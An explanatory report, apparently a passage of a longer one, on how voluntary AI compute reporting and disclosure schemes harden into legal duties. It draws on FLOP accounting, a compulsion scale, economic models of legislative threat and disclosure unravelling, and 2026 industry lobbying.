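# How voluntary AI monitoring and compute reporting become compulsory over time

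## Degrees of compulsion in monitoring, reporting and allocation

Compute reporting means telling a public authority, or the public, how much computing power ("compute") goes into building and running artificial intelligence (AI). In related schemes, developers publish the results of safety tests, data-centre operators disclose their electricity use, and cloud companies keep records of who rents their machines. Some of these schemes rest on a request or a promise and others on law, and a scheme can change from either kind to the other. For example, the United States created a reporting duty for very large AI models by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article.

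Governments took an interest in compute because it is easier to monitor than the other inputs to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. The owner of a chip can shut a user out, which nobody can do with a dataset that has already spread. The operations that chips perform can be counted. A few companies control key steps in making the chips.

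### What there is to report, and who knows it

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A model learns by working through data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Its training compute is the total number of FLOP this process takes. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's speed is then the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. In a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A total of 10^25 FLOP, a figure that matters in European law, would take about 53,000 of these chips a week.

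There are two ways to arrive at a model's total. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, set both out:

- From the hardware: number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × share of peak speed actually achieved.
- From the model: 6 × number of active parameters × number of training tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word).

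The six in the second formula is the sum of about two operations per parameter to pass one token forward through the model and about four for the backward pass that corrects the parameters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A fuller calculation that allows for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. The hardware method also gives a plausible result. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed near 10^15 FLOP per second. If they ran at 40 per cent of peak, the middle of the usual range, the smaller total would take about 67 days, which is within the two to four months that training runs of this class normally last.

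Calculating a model's training compute is easier than agreeing on which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run and exclude later refinement, which usually uses much less compute and is often done by other companies. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes both refinement and the generation of synthetic training data. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly updates the finished model's parameters and exclude abandoned experiments. One model can therefore have several defensible totals, and the choice between them matters much more for a model just below a legal limit than for one far above it.

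A reporting threshold is the level above which a duty to report applies. Lawmakers can set it in FLOP, computing cluster speed, megawatts of electrical capacity or company revenue. The European threshold for the most demanding duties is 10^25 FLOP, and the revoked American order used 10^26. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter, an easy way to find the models that deserve a closer look, because compute tracks danger only roughly. They also estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, new models would reach a threshold set at ten times the compute of the largest existing model in about twenty months, without any change in the law.

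Private companies hold most of the information an authority might want. A developer knows exactly how much compute it used to train a model, while outsiders estimate the amount from published details, which can be sparse. Erben and colleagues found that among the makers of the new "reasoning" models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about training methods or the use of compute. The owner of a data centre knows how many AI chips it contains. Satellite images show the building and its power supply, but most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, so an image alone may not show what they are being used for. Electricity use is recorded on the operator's meter and the supplier's bill. In the EU, operators with 500 kilowatts or more of installed computing equipment must also report their energy performance.

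Much AI development runs on chips rented from cloud companies. These companies bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), so they already know how much each customer uses, but they know less about what the chips are used for. Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip handles only very low-level instructions, though traffic patterns offer some clues. A cluster that serves users needs a constant internet connection, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored on site. A cloud company may also not know who is behind an account. A know-your-customer rule addresses this by requiring providers to verify their customers' identities and keep or report the record, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes such a rule, but also notes that a technology company that trains models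 on its own machines has no customer to identify, so a rule that covered only cloud rental would miss some of the largest users.

Deployment reporting covers what happens around and after training: the developer's tests of a model, its release, its use inside the company, and any incidents. Everyone can see a public release, but only the developer can see test results and internal use unless it chooses or is required to disclose them. Knowledge of an incident is often scattered among the developer, the business that used the model and the people harmed, and a cloud company's logs may connect them.

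### Measuring, passing on and sharing out

Monitoring, reporting and allocation are separate acts. Monitoring measures an activity. A cloud company that counts chip-hours to bill its customers is monitoring, even if it never shares the count outside the company. Reporting passes the measurement on, as when a developer tells an authority that its model has crossed a threshold. Allocation decides who gets the resource, as when the National AI Research Resource in the United States gives researchers access to government-supported computing.

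The law can require monitoring, reporting or allocation without requiring the other two. European rules treat monitoring and reporting as separate duties. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, developers must keep records of how they estimated their compute, and must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks if a model meets the 10^25 threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of cloud companies in regulation, also separates record-keeping from reporting. It suggests that cloud providers should often hold usage records themselves and release them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant, and that routine reporting to government should be reserved for cases like very large training runs.

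Allocation of computing power varies in the same way, from voluntary to compulsory. A researcher who never applies to the National AI Research Resource loses only the chance of computing time. Export controls on AI chips also determine who gets computing power, but a seller cannot opt out of them.

### Between voluntary and compulsory

Many rules are neither fully voluntary nor fully compulsory. A treaty may bind its parties but let them withdraw at a few months' notice. A declaration may state that it has no legal force and still describe in great detail what its signatories should do.

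*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers three dimensions for describing arrangements between voluntary and compulsory, each a matter of degree. The paper is about agreements among states, but its model of hard law is the domestic statute, such as a cap on emissions of a pollutant, so the scheme also applies to duties on companies.

**Obligation** is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. From strongest to weakest, the levels are unconditional commands, duties with escape clauses, duties to "endeavour", recommendations, and texts that expressly deny any intention to bind.

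**Precision** is the extent to which a rule leaves no doubt about what it requires. "Notify us of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP" is precise, apart from disagreement over what to count. "Report serious incidents" is much less precise until somebody defines "serious". A more precise rule is not always stricter. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour and take "drive slowly" to mean ten miles an hour less than usual. A speed limit of 55 would restrain these drivers less than the vague instruction.

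**Delegation** is how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps add to it.

The three dimensions can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and precise but delegates almost no authority. American antitrust law is binding but vague, and Abbott and colleagues rank it almost level with the hardest law because its courts and agencies have so much authority. A loosely worded duty to report AI incidents may therefore constrain a company more, if a strong regulator enforces it, than an exact FLOP threshold that no agency has power to apply. The three values also can't simply be added together. *The Concept of International Delegation* observes that precision can signal more legalization but less delegation, presumably because an exact rule leaves the delegate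 less to decide.

Rules do not necessarily harden over time. Ozone protection began in 1985 with a binding but general convention, gained precise limits in 1987 and later added a procedure for dealing with states that did not comply. The whaling regime stayed about as legalized while its content changed, and exchange-rate rules became less legalized when governments replaced fixed rates with floating ones. Abbott and colleagues take no position on whether law in general is increasing.

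### A scale of compulsion

Three sliding dimensions are too fine-grained for comparing schemes over time, so this report uses its own six-step scale, shown below. No authority uses this scale. It mainly follows obligation, with enforcement added at the top.

| Step | Name | A scheme belongs here when |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No scheme | nobody has organised a request for the information or a plan for sharing the resource |
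| 1 | Invitation | an authority or industry body has asked, and no named firm has committed itself |
| 2 | Public pledge | named firms have committed themselves in public, and no law or contract obliges them to do what they pledged |
| 3 | Conditional requirement | the duty binds only those who want something in return, such as a contract, a grant or protection from lawsuits |
| 4 | Legal duty | a law in force binds everyone in a described class, whatever they have or have not asked for |
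| 5 | Enforced legal duty | a court or authority has imposed a penalty or a binding order under that duty at least once |

A scheme is scored separately for each activity, class of firms and date, and gets the highest step whose test it passes. A country has no overall score, because it may be at step 4 on electricity use and step 2 on model tests. The substance of a text counts for more than its title, so a statute that only encourages firms to report counts as an invitation. A newly passed act does not change the score until it applies, and repeal lowers the score to the highest step that the remaining rules meet.

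A licence is also something a firm wants in return, so steps 3 and 4 need a further rule to separate them. A scheme is at step 3 if the firm could carry on the activity without the benefit, and at step 4 if it could not, because the requirement then works as a legal duty. A reporting condition attached to a research grant is therefore at step 3, while one attached to permission to sell models at all is at step 4.

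A voluntary code that helps firms meet a legal duty needs two scores, one for the duty and one for signing the code. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an example. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, firms may choose whether to sign, and those that adhere to an approved code can use it to show compliance, possibly with less paperwork and scrutiny. The legal duties are at step 4 or above. Signing the code is at step 3 because signatories get easier treatment in exchange.

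Step 5 deliberately departs from Abbott and colleagues, who leave actual compliance out of their definition of legalization so that they can still ask whether legalization makes people comply. The scale here records whether anyone has used the power to compel, not whether firms obey. A duty that every firm obeys from the first day may never lead to a penalty, in which case it stays at step 4. The steps are ranked, but the distances between them may not be equal, so an average of scores would be meaningless.

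### Hardening, tightening and function creep

Hardening is a change that makes a voluntary scheme more binding, in law or in practice. Several other changes can be mistaken for hardening, and one cloud company's log of chip-hours can illustrate them all.

Suppose a ministry asks the company to share yearly totals from the log, the company agrees, and a later law requires all cloud companies to do the same. The scheme has then hardened from step 1 or 2 to step 4. If the law then requires monthly figures, or lowers the threshold to include smaller customers, the duty has tightened, but it stays at step 4 because it was already a legal duty. Coverage, the share of an activity that falls under a duty, can also grow without any legal change, as training runs get larger and more of them cross a fixed threshold.

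If the tax authority then starts to use the same log to check the company's declared income, that is function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the original one. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it more narrowly, as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". On this definition, people argue about function creep because each extension looks like a small step but the result is a different system. In a workplace example from an AI Now Institute article, an employer introduces a system to control entry to company grounds and later uses it to track attendance. Function creep may accompany hardening, but either can happen without the other. A company can put its own log to new uses when no law requires it to, and a legislature can make a report compulsory while strictly limiting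 its purpose.

Finally, a legislature might order cloud companies to keep and submit such logs even though nobody had asked for them before. The score jumps from 0 to 4, but this isn't hardening because there was no earlier voluntary scheme. Counting such direct mandates as hardening would overstate how reliably voluntary schemes lead to law.

### Three hard cases

*A pledge whose breach could count as deception.* If a developer publicly promises to report its test results and then quietly stops, a consumer-protection authority could treat the promise as a false statement to customers. The scheme stays at step 2 because the law punishes the misleading statement but creates no duty to report. A rival that never made the promise has no such exposure, and the developer can usually end its own by openly withdrawing the pledge. The legal risk still makes the pledge more binding. If an authority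 brought a first case of this kind, pledges across the industry would become more binding in practice, but the scale is too coarse to reflect the change, so a note beside the score has to record it.

*A standard that matters only for winning public contracts* is at step 3. Abbott and colleagues describe a close parallel at the World Bank, whose detailed policies on environmental assessment become legally binding when a loan agreement incorporates them. A government contract likewise creates a legal duty only for the company that signs it. This classification is doubtful when the state is nearly the only buyer, because refusing the contract may then mean leaving the business. By the licence rule, the requirement would then move to step 4. Most AI developers have large private markets, so for them it would stay at step 3.

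*Step 4 is a legal duty that nobody enforces.* The reason it goes unenforced is worth recording beside the score. There may be no power to enforce it yet. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* says that the duties on developers began to apply on 2 August 2025 and that the Commission's powers to enforce them begin on 2 August 2026, so for a year those duties could not have reached step 5. An authority may also have the power and not use it, or there may have been nothing to punish. An unenforced duty is weaker than an enforced one but stronger than a pledge. Abbott and colleagues note that much domestic law also operates without close enforcement, and that those bound by a legal rule have to discuss its text and exceptions and can no longer simply answer that compliance does not suit them. They raise a doubt, however, about rules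 so general that nobody could tell whether conduct complies. Such a duty meets the test for step 4 on paper, but the score overstates how binding it is.

### Four routes upward

Four mechanisms can move a scheme up this scale. The first is legislative threat, where firms act because they expect a law if they don't, and any later law may be modelled on their practice. The second is market and contract pressure, where customers, investors and public purchasers require firms to meet a voluntary standard before doing business with them. The third is the re-use of measuring systems, since meters and records that already exist for billing or management make a later legal duty cheaper to impose. The fourth is a shortage or emergency, when a government that had relied on requests starts to dictate who must report and who gets the resource.

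## Threats of legislation and firms that ask for mandates

A firm that expects a law may find it cheaper to act before the law passes. Economists explained why in the 1990s, in research on pollution, and most of the evidence still comes from that field. AI developers deciding whether to publish their safety tests and cloud companies deciding whether to share their usage totals face the same choice between a known cost now and a possible larger one later.

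### What a firm will pay to avoid a law

Much later work builds on the model in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998). In the model, a regulator offers a firm a voluntary agreement. If the firm accepts, no law follows. If it refuses, the legislature passes a law with probability p. The legislative threat is this probability as the firm sees it.

SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching notes, derives the firm's choice from this sequence. Call the cost of the voluntary measures C_V and the cost of complying with the law C_M. A firm that refuses pays C_M if the law comes and nothing if it doesn't, which averages out at p × C_M. It therefore accepts if

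C_V ≤ p × C_M

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reporting law would cost a developer 20 million dollars and the developer puts the chance of such a law at 0.25. It will accept voluntary measures that cost up to 5 million. If an AI accident then makes headlines and the developer raises its estimate to 0.7, it will accept measures that cost up to 14 million, even though the content of the possible law has not changed.

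If public attention later moves on and p returns to 0.25, a developer that agreed to spend 14 million dollars no longer has a reason to spend more than 5 million, unless something binds it to the agreement. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, points out that almost all such agreements lack legal force, so a regulator can punish a breach only by going back to the legislature. Because that takes time, a firm may sign with no intention of complying, just to gain the delay. Suppose the developer counts a dollar of cost after the delay as 60 cents today. Even a law that is certain to pass then counts as a cost of only 12 million dollars, so the developer would do better to break its promise to spend 14 million than to keep it.

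### When no offer is enough

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) shows that when there is only one firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. The argument is easiest to follow in a similar model from *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010). Suppose p, the probability that the law passes, is 0.25, and the firm offers a quarter of the pollution cut that the law would require. Firms make the cheapest cuts first, so the offer costs the firm no more than a quarter of C_M, the cost of complying with the law. The first cuts also do the most good, so the regulator gets at least a quarter of the law's net benefit for certain, and neither side would do better by waiting.

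This result depends on a regulator who will accept a small, certain gain. Legislators may instead have a fixed minimum, perhaps because voters would see measures that achieve a quarter of what the law would as a surrender, and then there may be no deal. In the developer's case, suppose that legislators at first accept only voluntary measures that cost at least $12 million. After the accident, they might keep that minimum or demand everything the law would achieve. Voluntary measures can be cheaper than legal ones because the firm chooses its own method, so suppose that achieving everything costs $18 million voluntarily and $20 million under the law.

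| Situation (invented figures) | p | Most the developer will spend | Least the legislators will accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 0.25 | $5 million | $12 million | No agreement |
| After the accident, same minimum | 0.7 | $14 million | $12 million | Agreement at $12–14 million |
| After the accident, full result demanded | 0.7 | $14 million | $18 million | No agreement |

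The developer would agree to the full result only if p were at least 18/20, or 0.9. More generally, a firm will voluntarily do everything a law would require only if p is at least C_V / C_M. If flexibility saves the firm little, this ratio is close to 1, so the law has to be almost certain to pass. An accident can therefore strengthen a voluntary scheme or end it, depending on whether the accident does more to raise what firms will spend or what legislators demand.

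When several firms are involved, each would like the others to take the voluntary measures that keep the law away. This free-riding can make an agreement less likely, as Segerson and Miceli find, but it need not prevent one. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model an industry that must meet a joint target or face a tax, and find that some firms still have reason to take part while others free-ride. A reporting scheme for AI could survive in the same way, with a few large developers keeping it going while a competitor outside it benefits from the absence of a law without having to report.

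### Forestalling, and a test on toxic chemicals

Segerson and Miceli treat p as fixed, but firms can also try to make a law less likely by acting voluntarily, which is called forestalling. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a regulator has to put effort into getting a bill passed. If the firm has already cleaned up somewhat, the bill would achieve less, so the regulator tries less hard and p falls. The firm's early action benefits society if the only alternative is a law, but harms it if the regulator goes on to negotiate an agreement, because the firm then bargains under a weaker threat.

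In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (working paper 1998, journal version 2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett trace the threat of legislation to consumers. Those who want stricter rules have to inform themselves, find allies and agree on a strategy before they can lobby. In the model, firms first decide how much pollution to cut. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organise, and if they do, both sides lobby over the law. Consumers don't organise if the further improvement they could win is worth less to them than the cost of the campaign. Firms can therefore prevent a law by voluntarily cutting pollution by less than the law would have required.

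In this model, voluntary effort rises with the threat of legislation only up to a point. If organising is so expensive that consumers would never try, firms do nothing. As it gets cheaper, firms do more to keep consumers from organising. If it gets very cheap, preventing it can cost firms more than a fight over the law, and they may abandon the voluntary effort. Firms that coordinate can forestall legislation in more cases than firms that act separately, since each separate firm is tempted to leave the work to the rest. Maxwell and colleagues take this as an argument for letting competitors coordinate on pollution cuts.

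Maxwell and colleagues tested the link between the threat of regulation and firms' efforts to cut pollution, using 17 toxic chemicals whose release no regulation then limited. A 1986 law had made American manufacturers report their releases, and total releases of the 17 fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. The study compared states over those years by the amount released per dollar of goods shipped by the main industries responsible. It measured threat by membership per head in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Because pollution might itself affect who joins such groups, the study replaced each state's actual membership with a figure predicted from education, voting and other characteristics. States with higher predicted membership released significantly less per dollar shipped, after allowing for income, population and land and water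 area.

Membership is an indirect measure of threat, however. Conservationists may also complain to plant managers or boycott products, and either could reduce releases without any prospect of a law. States with more graduates may simply have cleaner industries. The result supports the claim that firms do more under threat, but it doesn't show whether their efforts prevented any legislation. Survey experiments have since examined that question more directly.

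### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried a voluntary code on a much larger scale. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s, when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls found that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one firm's carelessness hurt careful firms too. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, finds that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that citizens and governments distrust or consider inherently unsafe. Some saw Responsible Care as a way to head off regulation, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing.

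*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, examined whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to set up procedures, such as one for continually reducing waste, but let each firm decide how far to cut its emissions. Members assessed their own progress every year and reported it to the trade association. No outsider had to check these reports, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

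King and Lenox used reports of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms, of which between 130 and 160 were in the programme. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and sector would normally release in a given year. They counted a plant as dirty for its type if it released more than this. They then compared how fast members and non-members improved each year, both in total releases and relative to their sectors. Some of the calculations allowed for lasting differences between firms.

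King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care had made its members improve faster. The firms that joined tended to be larger, better known, and dirtier than others of their size and sector. King and Lenox had expected dirtier firms to join because they had the most to gain from a shared label that makes good and bad performers look alike. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit penalties.

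The comparison could miss benefits to non-members, which may also have improved because the codes told members to help their suppliers and customers with environmental management. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's overall improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. The industry replied in the same article that it had since replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Responsible Care stayed at step 3 on the scale of compulsion because it still bound only firms that wanted to belong to the association, but the condition of membership had become stricter.

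King and Lenox note that competition law often restricts the penalties competitors can agree among themselves, which limits how an association can punish its members. The nuclear power industry's association got around this by twice passing its own safety assessments to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

### Why a firm would ask for the law

In Segerson and Miceli's model, no firm would ask for a law, because having no law costs it nothing. A firm with competitors may have a reason to ask for one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a large developer already spends 10 million dollars a year on safety tests and reports, while a competitor of similar size spends nothing and can release its models sooner. A law requiring the same tests and reports might cost the large developer another 1 million in paperwork, while the competitor would have to spend the full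 11 million. The large developer gains from the law if ending its competitor's advantage is worth more than 1 million to it.

The same law would burden small companies most. Eleven million dollars is about 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns 10 billion, but 22 per cent for a start-up that earns 50 million, which may have to leave the market. Economists use the term *raising rivals' costs* for supporting a rule because it burdens others more. The SRCC notes mention a version in which firms take early voluntary action to promote regulations that put competitors at a disadvantage.

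A firm may also ask for a law because it thinks one is coming anyway. When p is close to 1, opposing the law achieves little, and the firm gains more by offering its own practice as a model for the law's contents than by trying to forestall it.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

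This illustrates the problem of the non-complying competitor, since a pause hurts a company most when others use the time to catch up. The change also fits Glachant's less generous account, in which a promise without legal force lasts until keeping it becomes a burden. Outsiders can't easily tell the two explanations apart. Either way, the pledge, at step 2 on the scale, gave the public no lasting protection. A company that will not pause alone also has a reason to want a rule that makes its competitors pause too.

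In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for more than voluntary measures. Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and a narrow exemption from antitrust law that would let competitors discuss it. In October Anthropic was offering lawmakers a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The newsletter AI Central, a critic of both companies, says that OpenAI had reversed its opposition to safety bills in California, as one would expect if it had come to see such laws as likely.

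Amodei's request resembles Maxwell and colleagues' case for coordination but goes further. They defend joint decisions about how much to pollute, and note that American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict sales or raise prices. An agreement to slow AI development could delay new products, which brings it closer to the agreements the law forbids.

The lack of a federal AI law also had disadvantages for these companies, contrary to the simple model's assumption. CNA reports that the US government forced Anthropic in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's draft bill would give a federal judge the power to suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, and would forbid all other agencies from doing so. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which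 enforces competition and consumer-protection law, was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers. A company in this position may prefer a statute with clear limits to orders it cannot predict, even if it doesn't care what its competitors do.

### Safety or protection from competition

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson attacked the companies' requests on 15 September. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He accused companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption of "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," according to a fuller version of the story in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made a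 similar complaint about Silicon Valley incumbents, though he has a commercial interest because Cohere competes with them.

AI Central makes the same charge about the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. It argues that the signatories already had all the controls they promised, and that the text allows for these to become law later. If that happened, the six would have written a rule they already met, while smaller developers would have to build the controls from scratch. This is a forecast about a law nobody has passed, and legislators who wanted a workable rule might well start from existing practice even if no company had lobbied for it.

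Anthropic and OpenAI base their case on the dangers of AI. Amodei said that AI agents, systems that act without constant human supervision, could be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months, and that the exemption need cover only "certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an exemption and said that OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety. This weakens the charge against OpenAI, at least, since Ferguson was most suspicious of the two requests together. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft bill was aimed at "the most powerful models", which would leave most small companies unaffected but offer less protection to a mid-sized competitor.

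Ferguson's view of the market offers some support to both sides. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August he had called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling. Falling costs give established companies more reason to want a barrier to entry, but they also make it easier for a newcomer to afford a fixed compliance cost.

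Motives are hard to observe, but the two readings predict different behaviour once a bill has detailed terms.

| Evidence | If the aim is protection | If the aim is to bind all powerful developers |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the firm wants covered | Small developers too, at a cost that does not shrink with size | Only developers of the most powerful models |
| What the rule would change for the firm | Little beyond paperwork | It adds duties the firm does not yet meet, or lets the state stop its releases |
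| Response to a stricter bill that exempts small developers | Opposition | Support, or objections to specific terms |
| Response to cheap public testing for newcomers | Opposition or silence | Support |
| Effects once the law applies | Fewer newcomers, and little change in safety practice | Newcomers keep arriving, and careless developers change their practice |

On the second row, Anthropic's draft counts against the protection reading because a court could halt the company's own models, which no voluntary commitment allows. But the power would be narrow, applying only to a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

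The draft would also override some state laws. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the draft is consistent with that position only if it is strong itself. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers had gone, but he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives. Anthropic's response to the FRONTIER Act is therefore a better test of its motives than the draft. A company that wants every powerful developer to be bound by rules should be willing to accept much of a stricter bill that it did not write, provided the bill spares small competitors.

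## Pressure from disclosure, contracts and public purchasing

Customers can put pressure on a developer to disclose even when no law is expected. If buyers take silence about test results or computing power as a bad sign, a developer that publishes nothing loses sales, and it loses more each time a competitor publishes. A large purchaser can also require disclosure in its contracts.

### How silence becomes expensive

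Economists call the first of these processes unravelling. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, set out the argument. In a hypothetical AI market, five developers have models with qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each developer knows its own model's quality, but buyers know only that there is one model of each quality, and they pay for the quality they expect.

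If all five developers publish nothing, buyers expect the average, 3, from every model. Developer 5 can sell at 5 instead by publishing its test results. Buyers then know that the other four average 2.5, which gives developer 4 a stronger reason to publish, then developer 3, then developer 2.

| Developers still silent | What buyers expect from each | Best silent developer | Its gain from publishing |
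|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the end only developer 1 is silent, so buyers know exactly what its model is worth. Developer 2 would have preferred everyone to stay silent, because its model sold for 3 when they did. But it publishes, since silence would now bring it only 1.5.

The chain works only if publishing is cheap and buyers can check the results, since developer 1 could otherwise claim to be a 5. Buyers also have to agree on what counts as better, know that a silent developer has results it could publish, and lower their estimate of that developer when it doesn't publish them.

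Suppose that by publishing, each developer loses the equivalent of 1.2 points of quality in staff time and revealed secrets. Developers 5 and 4 still publish, because they gain 2 and 1.5. Developer 3 would gain only 1, so it stays silent, and so do the two below it. In general, if the best silent developer has quality k, it gains (k − 1)/2 by publishing, and the chain stops when that gain is no more than the loss. If the loss is 2 points or more, nobody publishes.

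The cost of publishing may also differ between developers. Suppose that developer 5 has valuable secrets and would lose 2.5 by publishing, while the others can publish for nothing. Developers 4 and 3 publish, which leaves 1, 2 and 5 silent, and buyers expect 8/3, or about 2.67, from each of them. Developer 2 now has no reason to publish, because buyers would expect only 2 from it if it did. The strongest developer's decision to protect its secrets therefore lets the two weakest stay silent too.

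### Whether people read silence as bad news

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it. A receiver then acted on the information or on the sender's silence. The experiment also recorded the players' beliefs, which helps to explain their choices.

Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so disclosure was only partial. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, so withholding bad news was a sensible response.

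Suppose that, in the example of the five developers, such leniency means buyers expect 2.2 from any silent developer. Developers 3, 4 and 5 publish, while 1 and 2 stay silent and sell at 2.2. Their models average only 1.5, so buyers overpay even though no developer has lied.

The laboratory game simplifies a real market, where buyers of AI differ in how much they learn from experience. A bank that buys software every year can find out which suppliers had problems they didn't disclose, while someone choosing a chatbot gets little feedback about what its developer left out. The experiment therefore suggests that unravelling should go further among business customers than among consumers. An article on voluntary disclosure at VoxEU, a site where economists present research, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what a company's silence means.

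### When refusal stops being a free choice

*Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) applies the argument to personal data. People with clean medical records or impressive credit scores want to reveal them because they get better treatment. Everyone else may then have to reveal theirs too, since others will take a refusal as a bad sign. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell describes a future in which people who keep secrets look as if they have "something to hide".

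In a post for The Health Care Blog's *The Quantified Self* (2011), Peppet extended the point to devices that track their owners. A person who streams their location to friends can easily prove an alibi. Peppet asked whether people might one day be obliged to track themselves, for example to prove that they are good parents. The device would still be an ordinary, optional consumer product.

Peppet's argument exposes a weakness in legal protections that rest on consent. A rule that no one may take your medical data without permission does little for you if you would lose a job or an affordable insurance policy by refusing. The argument also exposes a limit of the scale of compulsion, because a scheme can become harder to refuse in practice without moving up the scale. If every large developer published its training compute and banks refused to buy from any that did not, the last developer not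 publishing would have little real choice, yet the scheme would remain at step 1 or 2.

However, the laboratory evidence suggests that the danger Peppet described depends on who is judging the refusal to disclose. An insurer that handles thousands of claims can learn what a refusal usually means, but a customer who decides only once has to guess.

### Do AI developers disclose more about compute?

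If unravelling were happening among AI developers, more of them should disclose their compute over time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, allows a rough check. It scores developers on 100 items, each worth one point or zero. The compute items include the number of FLOP in the final training run, the hardware, and the energy used.

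*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) reported an average score of 17 per cent on its compute items in October 2023. The average rose to 51 per cent in May 2024, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), then fell to 26 per cent in the December 2025 edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

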